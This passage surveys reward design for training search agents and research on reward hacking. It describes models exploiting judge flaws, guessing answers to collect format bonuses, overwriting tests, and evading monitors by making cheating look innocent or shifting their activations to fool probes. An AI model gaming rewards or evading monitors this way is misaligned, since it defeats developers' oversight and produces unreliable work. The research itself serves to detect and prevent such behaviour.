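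*TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives search agents a reward that satisfies this condition. The potential is the log-probability that a frozen copy of the agent assigns to the right answer after each turn, and zero at the end. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the agent answered an average of 41.7% of questions exactly right over seven question sets, compared with 37.3% for PPO and 28.5% for GRPO with outcome rewards. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the averages were 33.6% for TIPS, 30.2% for PPO and 30.9% for GRPO. Potential-based rewards can evidently help an agent learn even though they leave the goal unchanged.

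However, the theorem is about the best possible policy, not the one a training run reaches. Wang's prediction reward also used differences that cancelled over an attempt, apart from a small remainder, but GRPO standardised the step rewards before they could cancel. The reward's potential also depended on the agent's own predictions, so the theorem did not strictly apply. *TACO* (2026), which describes a progress reward for tool-using agents, includes a proof of the theorem but offers no guarantee for the full method, partly because of GRPO's normalisation.

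### Step scores that can't change the ranking

Most graders produce scores that are not differences in a potential. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, give two ways to convert such scores so that they cannot change which policy is best. Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) subtracts the attempt's own average from each step score:

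New step reward = step score − mean step score in the attempt

If three steps score +1, +1 and −1, subtracting their mean of 0.33 gives new rewards of +0.67, +0.67 and −1.33. The new rewards always add up to zero, so an attempt's total depends only on its answer. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) had already proved that an earlier form of GRM is equivalent to potential-based shaping. The other method, ADOPS, changes step scores only where necessary, raising them in right attempts and lowering them in wrong ones until no wrong attempt can score higher than a right one.

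Forbes and colleagues tested combining step and outcome rewards on about 84,000 stored solutions to 5,750 questions. Each line of reasoning had a label of +1 or −1. They added these labels to the outcome reward and found the highest-scoring solution to each question. With the original labels, 3.2% of all solutions were top-scoring but wrong and 7.4% were top-scoring and right, so about three in ten top-scoring solutions had a wrong answer. A long, plausible solution with a wrong answer could score higher than a shorter, correct one because it had more lines labeled +1. An existing correction called Delta increased the share of all solutions that were top-scoring but wrong to 13.5%, while GRM and ADOPS reduced it to zero.

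With GRM, the zero follows directly from the subtraction. The test did not involve training a model, so it does not show whether the converted scores still help an agent learn.

The guarantee also limits what these methods can do for auditability. Under GRM, a path whose steps all score +1 and a path whose steps all score −1 both get a step reward of zero throughout. If an agent can answer equally well from memory and from evidence, its total reward doesn't favour using the evidence. A developer who wants grounded paths for their own sake needs a reward that changes which policy is best, such as a sum or a gate, but this also gives the agent a reason to exploit the grader's mistakes.

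### Tying step scores to the outcome

PPR (Principle Process Reward) lets step scores affect the ranking but limits what a wrong attempt can earn. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, trained a grader to rate each search step from 0 to 1 against written principles, such as correctness and relevance. They then combine the ratings with the outcome by a rule called ReNorm:

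Step reward = step score + A − 1

A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and is also given as a reward at the end of the attempt. A step with a score of 0.8 earns 0.8 in a right attempt and −0.2 in a wrong one. No step in a wrong attempt can earn a positive reward.

For attempts with a single search, ReNorm is still a weighted sum, only with a larger reward for the answer. The difference grows with the number of searches. Suppose every search scores 0.8:

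| Attempt | Total under a plain sum | Total under ReNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Right, two searches | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Wrong, two searches | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Wrong, five searches | 4.0 | −1.0 |

Under the plain sum, the agent earns more from a long wrong attempt than from a short right one. ReNorm reverses this, but a right attempt with five such searches would earn 5.0, so extra searches still raise the reward when the answer is right. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns of this problem with any bonus an agent can earn at every step. The PPR agent did not exploit this, however, and settled at about one search per question.

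ReNorm had an average exact match of 0.491 across three question sets. The average was 0.446 when the step scores were added to the outcome reward, 0.436 when they were scaled down to the size of the outcome reward, and 0.384 when raw scores were used at each step. These agents trained with PPO, so GRPO's division by the group's spread did not cause the differences. The grader was fairly weak, with 61.3% accuracy on a benchmark of labelled search steps, which is a good reason not to let its scores outweigh the outcome reward.

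### Information gain and redundant searches

IGPO uses nearly the same measure of progress as TIPS but combines it with the outcome differently. The reward for a turn is:

ln(probability of the reference answer after the turn) − ln(probability before it)

A search that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4 gets a reward of about 1.39, and one that raises it from 0.4 to 0.5 gets 0.22. The program standardises these rewards across the group, standardises the outcome rewards separately, and gives each turn a discounted sum of its own reward and all later ones. The turn rewards no longer cancel, so the shaping theorem doesn't apply.

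*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, which introduced the method, presents it partly as a remedy for groups in which every attempt gets the same outcome reward, so the agent learns nothing from that reward. But in those groups, the step rewards alone determine what the agent learns.

*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared IGPO with Search-R1, GiGPO and Tree-GRPO, using the same training questions, search engine and code. GiGPO compares steps that different attempts took from similar situations, and Tree-GRPO branches off new attempts from the middle of existing ones. Search-R1, which uses a simple outcome reward, had the highest average accuracy in three of five combinations of model and format. IGPO's average accuracy ranged from 29.7% to 49.1%, the latter almost level with the best method.

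The researchers then examined the searches of four agents based on an 8-billion-parameter model. At each step, they also had the untrained model write a query from the same history. The table shows how much of the supporting evidence the queries retrieved (recall) and how much of what they retrieved had already appeared (overlap). The last two columns show the untrained model's figures in brackets.

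| Method | Right answers | Searches | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 64.0% | 2.00 | 37.2% (41.7%) | 4.2% (7.9%) |
| GiGPO | 63.5% | 1.67 | 49.6% (40.0%) | 10.5% (7.6%) |
| IGPO | 66.1% | 3.00 | 43.1% (43.6%) | 40.2% (36.0%) |
| Tree-GRPO | 59.5% | 2.05 | 39.8% (42.6%) | 26.5% (8.7%) |

IGPO's agent searched the most, and about 40% of what it retrieved was repetition. Zhao and colleagues explain that when an answer is wrong, the information-gain rewards dominate the update and push the agent to keep searching. The untrained model repeated nearly as much when it continued from the same histories, so the agent's main fault was probably that it searched for too long, not that it wrote worse queries. The extra searches didn't obviously hurt accuracy, since this agent also had the most correct answers, but they give a reader more to check.

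IGPO does not always lead to redundant searching. In the same study, the same model averaged 1.47 searches when trained on batches of 64 questions instead of 32, and a different base model averaged one search.

Finer credit did not reliably improve the queries either. GiGPO's agent wrote queries that found more evidence, but it stopped searching sooner. Tree-GRPO's agent wrote more repetitive queries that found less evidence. Only Search-R1's agent wrote less repetitive queries than the untrained model, but they also found less evidence. The study did not measure whether the agents' claims were grounded, so these results cover only the search part of the path.

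It did find that outcome rewards can favour memory over evidence. The 2018 copy of Wikipedia that many of these experiments use lacked necessary documents for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions. During training, Search-R1's agent still answered 1,697 of them correctly at least once. On 866 of these, some attempts were right and others wrong, so the outcome reward reinforced answers that probably came from memory. A reliable evidence gate would have given those answers no reward. Adding the missing documents before training improved accuracy by about 2 to 6 points, more than switching between most of the methods did.

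### Choosing steps without training on the scores

A developer can also leave the agent as it is and use step scores only to choose among steps it proposes. Lee, Prasad and colleagues (2026) do this in *PRInTS* with a separate 4-billion-parameter scorer. At each point, the agent proposes four next steps, each with its reasoning and a tool call. The scorer writes an analysis of each step and rates it, and the program carries out the highest-rated step.

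To train the scorer, Lee and colleagues had an agent finish each question eight times from before a step and eight times from after it. The target score is:

Score = (share of right answers after the step − share before it) × 4

If three of eight continuations succeed before a step and five after it, the step scores +1. Training also rewarded the scorer for rating the better of two alternative steps higher, and this took only about 2,000 pairs. The scorer also keeps a running summary of the path, which worked better as input than the full history.

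Averaged over three benchmarks, the scorer raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 29.5% to 38.8%. Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent that already had extensive training in search, improved from 62.9% to 66.8%. On GAIA alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 40.0% to 44.0%. Developers can use the method even with models whose weights they can't access, but the agent has to write several candidates for every step.

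Because the agent never trains on the scores, it can't learn to tailor its steps to the scorer. Every step is one that the original agent might have written. Choosing examples for the agent to imitate, as SmartSearch does in its first stage, lacks this advantage because the agent then trains on whatever passed the filter.

Selecting among candidate steps can still go wrong, since a larger set is more likely to include a step that the scorer overrates. On the middle level of GAIA, accuracy rose as the number of candidates increased to eight but fell at sixteen. The scorer increasingly gave its highest scores to steps that seemed likely to resolve some uncertainty, even when another candidate already contained the right answer, so the agent kept exploring until it ran out of steps.

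The PRInTS scorer also predicts whether a step will help the agent reach the right answer, not whether evidence supports the step. A proposed step that states the Hawaii governor's party from memory should therefore score high if it makes a right answer more likely. A developer who wanted auditable paths could instead use an evidence check to choose among candidate steps, but this would help only if the agent proposed at least one well-grounded step.

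## How agents learn to please the grader

With more candidate steps, PRInTS became more likely to pick one that its scorer overrated. Reinforcement learning worsens this problem because it samples many thousands of attempts and then makes the overrated ones more likely.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a grader's score as a sum:

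Score = true quality + bias + noise

Random noise in a grader's scores doesn't favor any way of writing on average. Bias is a consistent preference for some feature of the text, such as length or flattery, so a policy can raise its score by producing that feature more often. By one definition, reward hacking occurs when the average contribution of bias to the score rises during training while true quality stays level or falls.

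Suppose a grader adds 0.1 for any think block that quotes the latest passage. The agent tries the Hawaii question four times, does equally well each time, and quotes the passage in two of the attempts. The rewards differ only by the 0.1 bonus, so GRPO reinforces the two attempts with quotations. Later attempts will contain more quotations, whether or not the agent reads any better or intends to deceive anyone.

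The difference between bias and noise matters in practice. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) showed this with a 4-billion-parameter model that was learning to write code and could cheat by overwriting the tests. A monitor penalised the attempts it flagged as cheating. The researchers simulated some of the monitors by randomly flipping a share of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy prevented cheating at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. The model could learn to exploit the real monitors' consistent mistakes, but the simulated monitors' random mistakes had no pattern to learn.

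### Which flaw a policy finds first

A judge may have many flaws, but training can reinforce only the ones that the policy happens to trigger. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this fact to predict reward hacking before it began. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, and its only reward came from a judge that compared its answers with reference answers. Some such judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. For each of 14 patterns of this kind, they computed:

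Exposure = share of the policy's responses that show the pattern × share of problems on which the judge accepts it

Each training step used 256 responses. A pattern that makes up 2% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time would earn about 3.1 rewards per step. One that makes up 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time would earn about 2.3. The more common pattern should therefore spread first, even though it fools the judge less often.

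The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time it started with the pattern that had the highest exposure. The pattern that fooled the judge most often was first in only six of those runs, and the pattern the policy produced most often was first in only two. The judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of exploitation. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

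These patterns were so rare in the original model (19 of 174,760 responses) that Lyu and colleagues had to plant them by fine-tuning. In control runs without the planted patterns, the policy did not exploit any flaws within 300 steps. The study therefore predicts which flaw a policy will find first, but not how often policies find flaws without planted patterns.

Exploitation occurred only on problems that the model seldom solved. An accepted trick was often the only success in its group there, so it received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have earned on easy problems. Wong and colleagues found a similar pattern in their coding task. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run on the hardest problems and in 60% of runs on the easiest. Developers of search agents often choose hard questions, so they may be training under the conditions that most favour exploitation.

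### A bonus for the answer's format

Those experiments did not involve search agents, but developers at Amazon encountered a simple case of reward hacking in one. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 106-billion-parameter model in several stages, one of which taught it to search the web. An early version of the reward for that stage included a bonus for putting the final answer in a box. The agent learned to collect the bonus by guessing without using any tools, so the developers removed the bonus. They do not report how often the agent guessed this way.

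The agent could earn the bonus even if its answer was wrong. On a hard question, a guess could still earn some reward, while a long search might exhaust the agent's budget before it produced any answer. The format reward had a different effect on Search-R1, which kept searching but stopped writing out its reasoning about the results.

In the new reward, a judge scores the final answer from 0 to 1, but the agent gets no credit unless it makes at least two successful tool calls. Badly formed tool calls can halve the score, and an attempt that runs out of budget without an answer gets −0.1. Chang and colleagues also removed about a quarter of the training questions because the model had answered them correctly without tools in at least one of eight tries.

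They acknowledge that the program checks whether the tool calls ran, but not whether the answer depends on what they returned. If the Hawaii agent could name the governor's party without searching, it could run two irrelevant searches and still earn full credit, which is a form of tool-call hacking. Removing questions that the model can answer from memory makes this less likely, and the researchers look for remaining cases by reading the agent's paths.

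Random errors in the training judge's scores caused a separate problem. An agent can't learn to exploit such errors, but they can still slow its progress. The judge sometimes gave the same answer different scores, and GRPO amplified these differences by dividing by the standard deviation. Without the division, the agent's pass rate on held-out questions ranged from 55.8% to 64.8% during training, compared with 49.7% to 58.7% with it.

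### Step scores that discourage searching

Scoring every search can teach an agent to search less, even if no score is negative. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-Call Reward Model*, found this with a grader that rates each tool call from 0 to 1. They trained the grader on labels from a larger model, which gave each call a 1 if it was necessary and well made, and a 0 otherwise.

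The problem came from how GRPO compared the scores. Later searches tend to score lower because they build on earlier mistakes. Suppose two attempts at a question receive these scores:

| Attempt | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If the program compares all four scores with their mean of 0.65, both second searches fall below it and get negative advantages, which the agent can avoid by stopping after one search. Ma and colleagues instead compare each search only with others at the same position. The mean for second searches is 0.45, so attempt A's second search gets a positive advantage.

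The agent averaged 2.36 tool calls per question when the program compared all the searches together, and 2.72 when it compared them by position. Accuracy was also lower with the first method, at 41.18% instead of 42.47%, so the agent had not simply become more efficient. The differences are modest, but they show that an accurate grader can still produce the wrong incentive if the program handles its scores badly.

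The grader's criteria can also distort the agent's behaviour. When Ma and colleagues rewarded calls only for being well made, the agent made too many and had the lowest accuracy of the versions they compared. Rewarding calls only for being necessary reduced their number but may have lowered their quality. Using both criteria gave the highest accuracy.

### Judges with written criteria

Graders for research reports and other open-ended tasks often score a response against a rubric, a list of written criteria. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that a judge marks as met. Two studies from 2026 examined how policies exploit such judges. Neither used search agents, but many of the same difficulties arise when a judge checks an agent's claims against a list.

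Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. To separate real from apparent gains, they had one judge give the rewards and a panel of three stronger models from different companies check the results against the same criteria. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to count as met. They then calculated what share of these all three panel members rejected:

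| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, supported this. They peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450, although the training reward kept rising. With the stronger judge, HealthBench scores kept improving until training ended.

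The researchers had a language model describe the reason for each of 53,447 false credits, then grouped the reasons into three kinds. The last column gives examples of each kind, using the Hawaii question.

| What the judge accepted | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only part of what the criterion required | 36.0% | The answer gives the governor's party but omits the bills on global warming |
| Something the response did not state | 34.6% | The judge infers that Lingle was the sixth governor |
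| A related topic or idea instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | The answer discusses Lingle's environmental views but not the bills |

The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions. A better judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward a worse response if the criteria omit something important. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the model trained with the stronger medical judge against the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

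The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things a response should contain, such as facts and disclaimers, and only 8.6% to things it should avoid or get right. During training, answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The researchers did not test whether changing the rubric weights would prevent this. A rubric for search agents that lists facts to find and cite could have the same weakness, because each extra claim might satisfy another criterion.

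Wang and colleagues took the opposite approach and planted a known bias in the reward:

Reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 if the response contains the planted feature

The planted features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the response itself and a fixed output format. Because the researchers knew how much of each reward came from the planted feature, they could tell when the model's reward rose only because of the bonus. The ordinary judge's score is still only a stand-in for true quality, since that judge may have its own biases.

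The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset. On HealthBench, it scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

Features that already accompanied good answers tended to spread sooner. On an instruction-following dataset, the model began exploiting particular words at around step 116 and self-praise at around step 478. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but if the pattern holds for search agents, a grader's bias towards neat citations would be risky, because well-supported answers probably contain them too.

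### Whether fake citations are reward hacking

A model might invent citations because it can't recall real ones, or because training rewards answers that look well sourced. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026) reports an attempt to separate these explanations. The study was pre-registered, meaning the researcher published the predictions and analysis plan before querying any model. The models answered without a search tool, so the study tested their training more than their use of evidence.

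The researcher wrote 900 questions about US federal cases, scientific papers and medical research. A third asked for well-known sources, a third for obscure but real ones, and a third for sources that did not exist. Twelve models answered every question under four prompts. The models came from three families, each with a base model and three later stages of post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. An automated checker and a language model with web search then looked for each citation.

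The main prediction was that, with post-training, fabrication would rise most steeply on questions about obscure sources. A model is unlikely to remember either obscure or non-existent sources, so if it only lacked knowledge, it should treat questions about both alike. The prediction failed because, although fabrication rose sharply with post-training, the rise was not significantly steeper for obscure sources than for well-known ones. After the researcher added three models, the estimated rise was slightly less steep for obscure sources.

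The second prediction was that asking for citations would raise fabrication more in post-trained models than in base models, and this one held. The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation:

| Models | Plain question | Question that asks for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations raised the post-trained models' rate to only about 45%, so length does not explain the result. The low rates for base models are less informative because these models rarely cited anything. One base model added later also fabricated more when asked for citations.

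The third prediction was that a simple classifier could detect fabrication from a model's internal states. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.434, while one trained on citations reached 0.886. The researcher had the resources to run this test only on an 8-billion-parameter model, not the planned 70-billion-parameter one.

The fourth prediction concerned a grader that looks only at surface features and never checks whether a source exists. This grader preferred post-trained answers to base ones in 85.8% of pairs. That figure fell to 51.6%, almost no preference, among pairs with equal numbers of citations, so the grader was rewarding the number of citations rather than how convincing they looked.

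The study found it possible, but not proven, that reward hacking caused the rise in fabrication. The models may instead have been following the instruction to cite something. Most of the rise had also occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when models learn by imitating examples, not from rewards, which weakens the case for reward hacking. Showing that a reward causes fabrication would require changing the reward during training, which this study did not do.

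On a sample of 150 citations, the checking process agreed with the researcher's labels about 72% of the time after weighting, and its strictness changed partway through. It often called real citations fabricated, so the true fabrication rates may be lower. The effect of asking for citations held up under a more conservative analysis, which reduced the difference between post-trained and base models from 47.8 to 33.5 percentage points.

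### Penalising what a monitor catches

Developers can also penalise bad behaviour to try to remove it, but in 2025 OpenAI researchers found that penalising bad reasoning can teach a model to hide it rather than stop. Wong and colleagues studied when this evasion happens. Their model wrote no reasoning before its answers, so they looked for evasion in its responses and internal states.

The coding task used two kinds of monitor, a language model that read the response and a probe (a small classifier) that read the internal activations of the model being trained. With a simple penalty from either monitor, the model being trained still learned to cheat in most runs.

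When trained against the language-model judge, the model learned to make its cheating look innocent. Explanations after the code appeared in 29% of cheating responses, compared with 5% without a monitor, and printed test cases with labels rose from 5% to 21%. Each feature was only weakly linked to the judge's mistakes. When trained against the probe, the model first found ways of cheating that the probe already missed. Later, its internal activations also shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score. A search agent could similarly mislead a judge by writing reassuring think blocks, though nobody tested that here.

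Weak or rare penalties did not stop the cheating. Strong penalties reduced it, but they also made up more of the reward, so the model had more to gain from evading the monitor. With the strongest graded penalty, 40% of runs collapsed and produced almost only wrong answers. Dropping flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them prevented the shift in activations, but the model could still cheat in ways the probe missed. With the language-model judge, dropping attempts did not help.

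Wong and colleagues got better results by combining several changes: a more capable judge, more flagged attempts and easier training problems. They tested this combination on a task in which the model wrote short biographies and could get a higher reward by adding facts at the expense of accuracy. The original judge had no effect on reward hacking, while the combination cut its rate by 86.2 percentage points. The task resembles writing a research report, but the model had no search tool and no sources to cite.

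Changing the training data can therefore help where a penalty alone does not. Su and colleagues found something similar with search-style fact-checkers. Training on swapped labels slightly reduced the fact-checkers' reliance on trust labels, but extra rewards did not.

### Held-out graders, changing criteria and thresholds

A held-out grader, one that takes no part in training, can reveal gains that exist only in the training reward. Some evidence from search agents suggests that gains can pass this test. MedAgent-R1's lower fabrication rate held up with two judges that had not supplied its reward. Rufus-Air's search training raised accuracy by 3.0 to 5.4 percentage points on three benchmarks, as measured with a different judge and search engine from those used in training. These accuracy gains do not show whether the search paths supported the answers.

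On other tasks, held-out graders sometimes failed along with the training grader. In three of Wong and colleagues' coding runs, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points as the model learned to evade it. Three other judges, which never supplied a reward, lost 30 to 34 points on the same responses. A held-out judge can therefore miss the same faults as the training judge, even if it comes from another company. Judges that seemed equally accurate before training also differed once it began, and the more capable ones tended to hold up better.

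Mahmoud and colleagues developed a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. This gap should shrink as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weaker judge, the gap stopped shrinking around when the panel's scores peaked, while the training judge's scores continued to rise. A developer could use this to decide when to stop training, though it would not show which responses exploited the judge.

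Changing the criteria during training might prevent a policy from settling on one flaw. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest updating rubrics as a next step, but none of the studies described here tested this. The closest evidence comes from Lyu and colleagues, who blocked one known pattern with a fixed rule before four of their mathematics runs. In three of the four, their exposure scores correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit next. A policy may therefore just move to another flaw when one is fixed, unless the developer keeps checking for new ones.

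A hard threshold for each claim stops an agent from offsetting one bad citation with several good ones. The evidence from search agents is that MedAgent-R1's gate reduced fabrication. However, the version without the gate also penalised claims below the threshold, so the comparison shows the benefit of making credit for the answer depend on the evidence. It doesn't show that a hard threshold works better than a graded score.

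A threshold also doesn't prevent the agent from being rewarded for claims that the checker wrongly passes. MedAgent-R1's checker missed some unsupported claims, and an agent that learned to write such claims would get full credit for them. Developers could check for this risk before training by adapting Lyu and colleagues' method. They would measure how often the agent makes each kind of citation error and how often the checker accepts it, then address the kinds of error that would earn the most reward.

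## Testing whether the recorded path produced the answer

A grader can't tell whether a path produced the answer just by reading the path, so researchers use several tests in which they change something and observe how the agent behaves. In the table, an agent passes a test if its behavior is consistent with its answer depending on what the researchers changed.

| What researchers do | What they measure | What a pass rules out |
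|---|---|---|
| Take away the search tool | Whether the agent now fails | The agent could have answered from memory alone |
| Remove a supporting passage | Whether the answer changes | The agent would have given the same answer without the passage |
| Replace a fact in a passage with a false one | Whether the answer follows the false fact | The agent ignored the passage and kept to its memory |
| Ask about facts newer than the model's training | Whether the agent answers correctly | The answer came from memory |
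| Contradict a step in the written reasoning | Whether the answer changes | The rest of the path ignored that step |
| Alter the model's internal activations at that step | Whether the answer changes to a predicted one | The answer came by an internal route that bypassed the step |

Passing the test shows only that the part the tester changed affected the answer. If the Hawaii agent answers "Democratic" after a tester edits the second passage, that passage mattered, but the first one may not have.

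*FIDES* (2026), a study of conflicts between retrieved text and a model's memory, explains why testers edit a fixed passage. On an ordinary question, a wrong answer may mean that the search found nothing useful or that the model ignored what it found. If the tester supplies the passage, poor retrieval can't be the cause. Two of the study's question sets include only questions on which the model has a strong memory, so that the edited passage contradicts that memory.

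### Taking away the tool, then the evidence

*LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) applies several of these tests to much larger agents than most of the training studies used. The open models among them have 230 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters.

The researchers first removed all tools and gave each model four tries at every question in four benchmarks. The share of questions with at least one correct answer ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% across models and benchmarks. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 had the highest score without tools, 44.5%, and gained 28.5 points with search. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4% without tools and gained 49.4 points. With search, the two models scored within about three points of each other, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro relied on it much more.

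A right answer without tools shows only that the agent could have answered from memory, as with HiPRAG's re-asking test. One right answer in four tries may also be a lucky guess.

The next test used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. The researchers removed every document that supported a correct answer and left the search tool working. The table shows the share of questions that each model got right at least once in four tries.

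| Model | No tools | Search without supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with a search engine that returned useless results than with no search engine. The researchers attribute this to "intrinsic knowledge dependence", by which they mean that agents guess an answer from memory, search mainly to confirm it, and get lost when they find no confirmation. They argue that a robust agent would have discounted the useless results and kept its original answer.

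### Whether misleading documents explain the fall

Some of the documents left in the collection were irrelevant, but others were "hard negatives", which look relevant to the question but don't help answer it. These could mislead an agent that was trying to learn from its search results into a wrong answer. Accuracy would then fall because the agent trusted the evidence too much, which is nearly the opposite of using search only for confirmation.

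The instructions also differed. Without tools, the instruction was to make a best educated guess when uncertain, while the default search prompt included an instruction to avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that suspected the right answer was therefore supposed to state it without tools but withhold it after a fruitless search. Part of the 20-point gap may reflect how readily the models guessed.

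A more basic problem with reading the fall as a sign of performative search is that an agent whose answers depend on its evidence should also fail when that evidence disappears. When MedAgent-R1 lost more accuracy than its outcome-only counterpart after a similar change, this counted as partial evidence that its training had worked. The same kind of drop can't show dependence on evidence in one study and dependence on memory in another unless something else distinguishes the two cases.

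The result rules out the simplest performative agent, which already knows the answer and searches only for show, because such an agent would have scored about the same with and without tools. As with MedAgent-R1, however, the agent may still recall the answer from memory but withhold it until a search returns a supporting passage.

Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the test with only irrelevant documents and using the same instructions about guessing in both conditions. They could also count how many lost answers became refusals and how many became names from the misleading documents. Many refusals would suggest that the agent needs confirmation, while many names from the documents would suggest that the documents misled it.

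### Where the queries came from

The researchers also traced where the key information in each query first appeared. If it appeared in the agent's own reasoning before it appeared in any search result, they counted the query as coming from the model. For every model, more than half of the queries came from the model by this measure, rising to over 60% in later rounds. After a failed search, the agents often just reworded the query.

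This fits the idea that agents search to confirm guesses, but a query that starts with the model's own idea can be good research. Kimi K2.6 looked for the state with the mountain bluebird by checking one American state after another. It recalled the names of the states from memory, but it tested them against evidence and rejected most of them.

Agents also made little visible use of what they found. After a search returned a document supporting the answer, the researchers checked whether the evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within three rounds. It did in 24.7% of cases for GLM-5.1 and 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2, with the other two models in between. These low rates should concern anyone who hopes to audit the path, but the check only detects evidence that appears in the text, and a passage can influence an agent's answer without appearing there.

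### Questions about recent facts

A tester can avoid much of this ambiguity by asking about facts that weren't in the model's training data. *LiveBrowseComp* introduces a benchmark of 335 questions, each with at least one clue that depends on a fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The facts come from databases of news, films, games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. The researchers excluded widely reported events because a model might have learned about them late in training.

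One question describes a software vulnerability disclosed in 2026, links it to an older flaw in an email marketing tool, and asks for the year of that flaw. The answer is 2020, but the question's route to it relies on information from 2026.

Human checkers confirmed each answer, and looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones. The researchers dropped a question if older pages could replace all of them, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, the average scores over four tries included:

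| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT 5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

The reported drop of roughly 25 to 40 points holds for nine of the eleven models tested. DeepSeek v3.2 is the clear exception. It had the lowest BrowseComp score of the eleven but beat five of the others on recent facts.

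Harder questions could also cause such a drop, so the researchers had people who had not written the questions try both benchmarks using only web search. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar times. This is good evidence that the two sets are about equally hard for people, but weaker evidence that they are equally hard for agents. The agents all used one search service, which may cover obscure new pages less well than old ones.

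The agents also answered many BrowseComp questions in very few turns, as one would expect if they already suspected the answers. They did this far less often on questions about recent facts.

An agent that answers a question on this benchmark correctly almost certainly had to search for the answer. On older questions, a grader cannot establish this by reading the path. But an agent that searches properly on this benchmark may still answer from memory when it already knows the answer. The test is also less useful for models trained after the spring of 2026, which may have learned these facts.

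### Contradicting a step in the reasoning

The tests so far change what an agent can find. They don't show whether its think blocks affected the answer, since an agent could depend on every passage and still give made-up reasons for its conclusions.

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) tested whether an agent's written reasoning produced its answer, using an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent answered a question and wrote out its reasoning. A program then replaced the first step with one that contradicted it, and the agent continued from there. A second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated how similar the old and new answers were on a scale from 0 to 1. If the answers were nearly the same despite a strong contradiction, the case counted as a violation.

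| Subject | Average similarity | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.938 | 92% |
| Science | 0.970 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.671 | 20% |

In one case, the program made the agent start from the premise that people do not cause climate change, but the new answer was almost identical to the original (similarity 0.97). Khanzadeh concludes that on factual questions, the agent answers from memory and its stated reasoning largely doesn't determine the answer.

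The design allows a more charitable explanation. The agent wrote all the later steps afresh, so it could notice and correct the false premise, and Khanzadeh reports that it often did. Openly rejecting a false premise and keeping the original answer is not dishonest reasoning, and a search agent should do the same with a bad web page.

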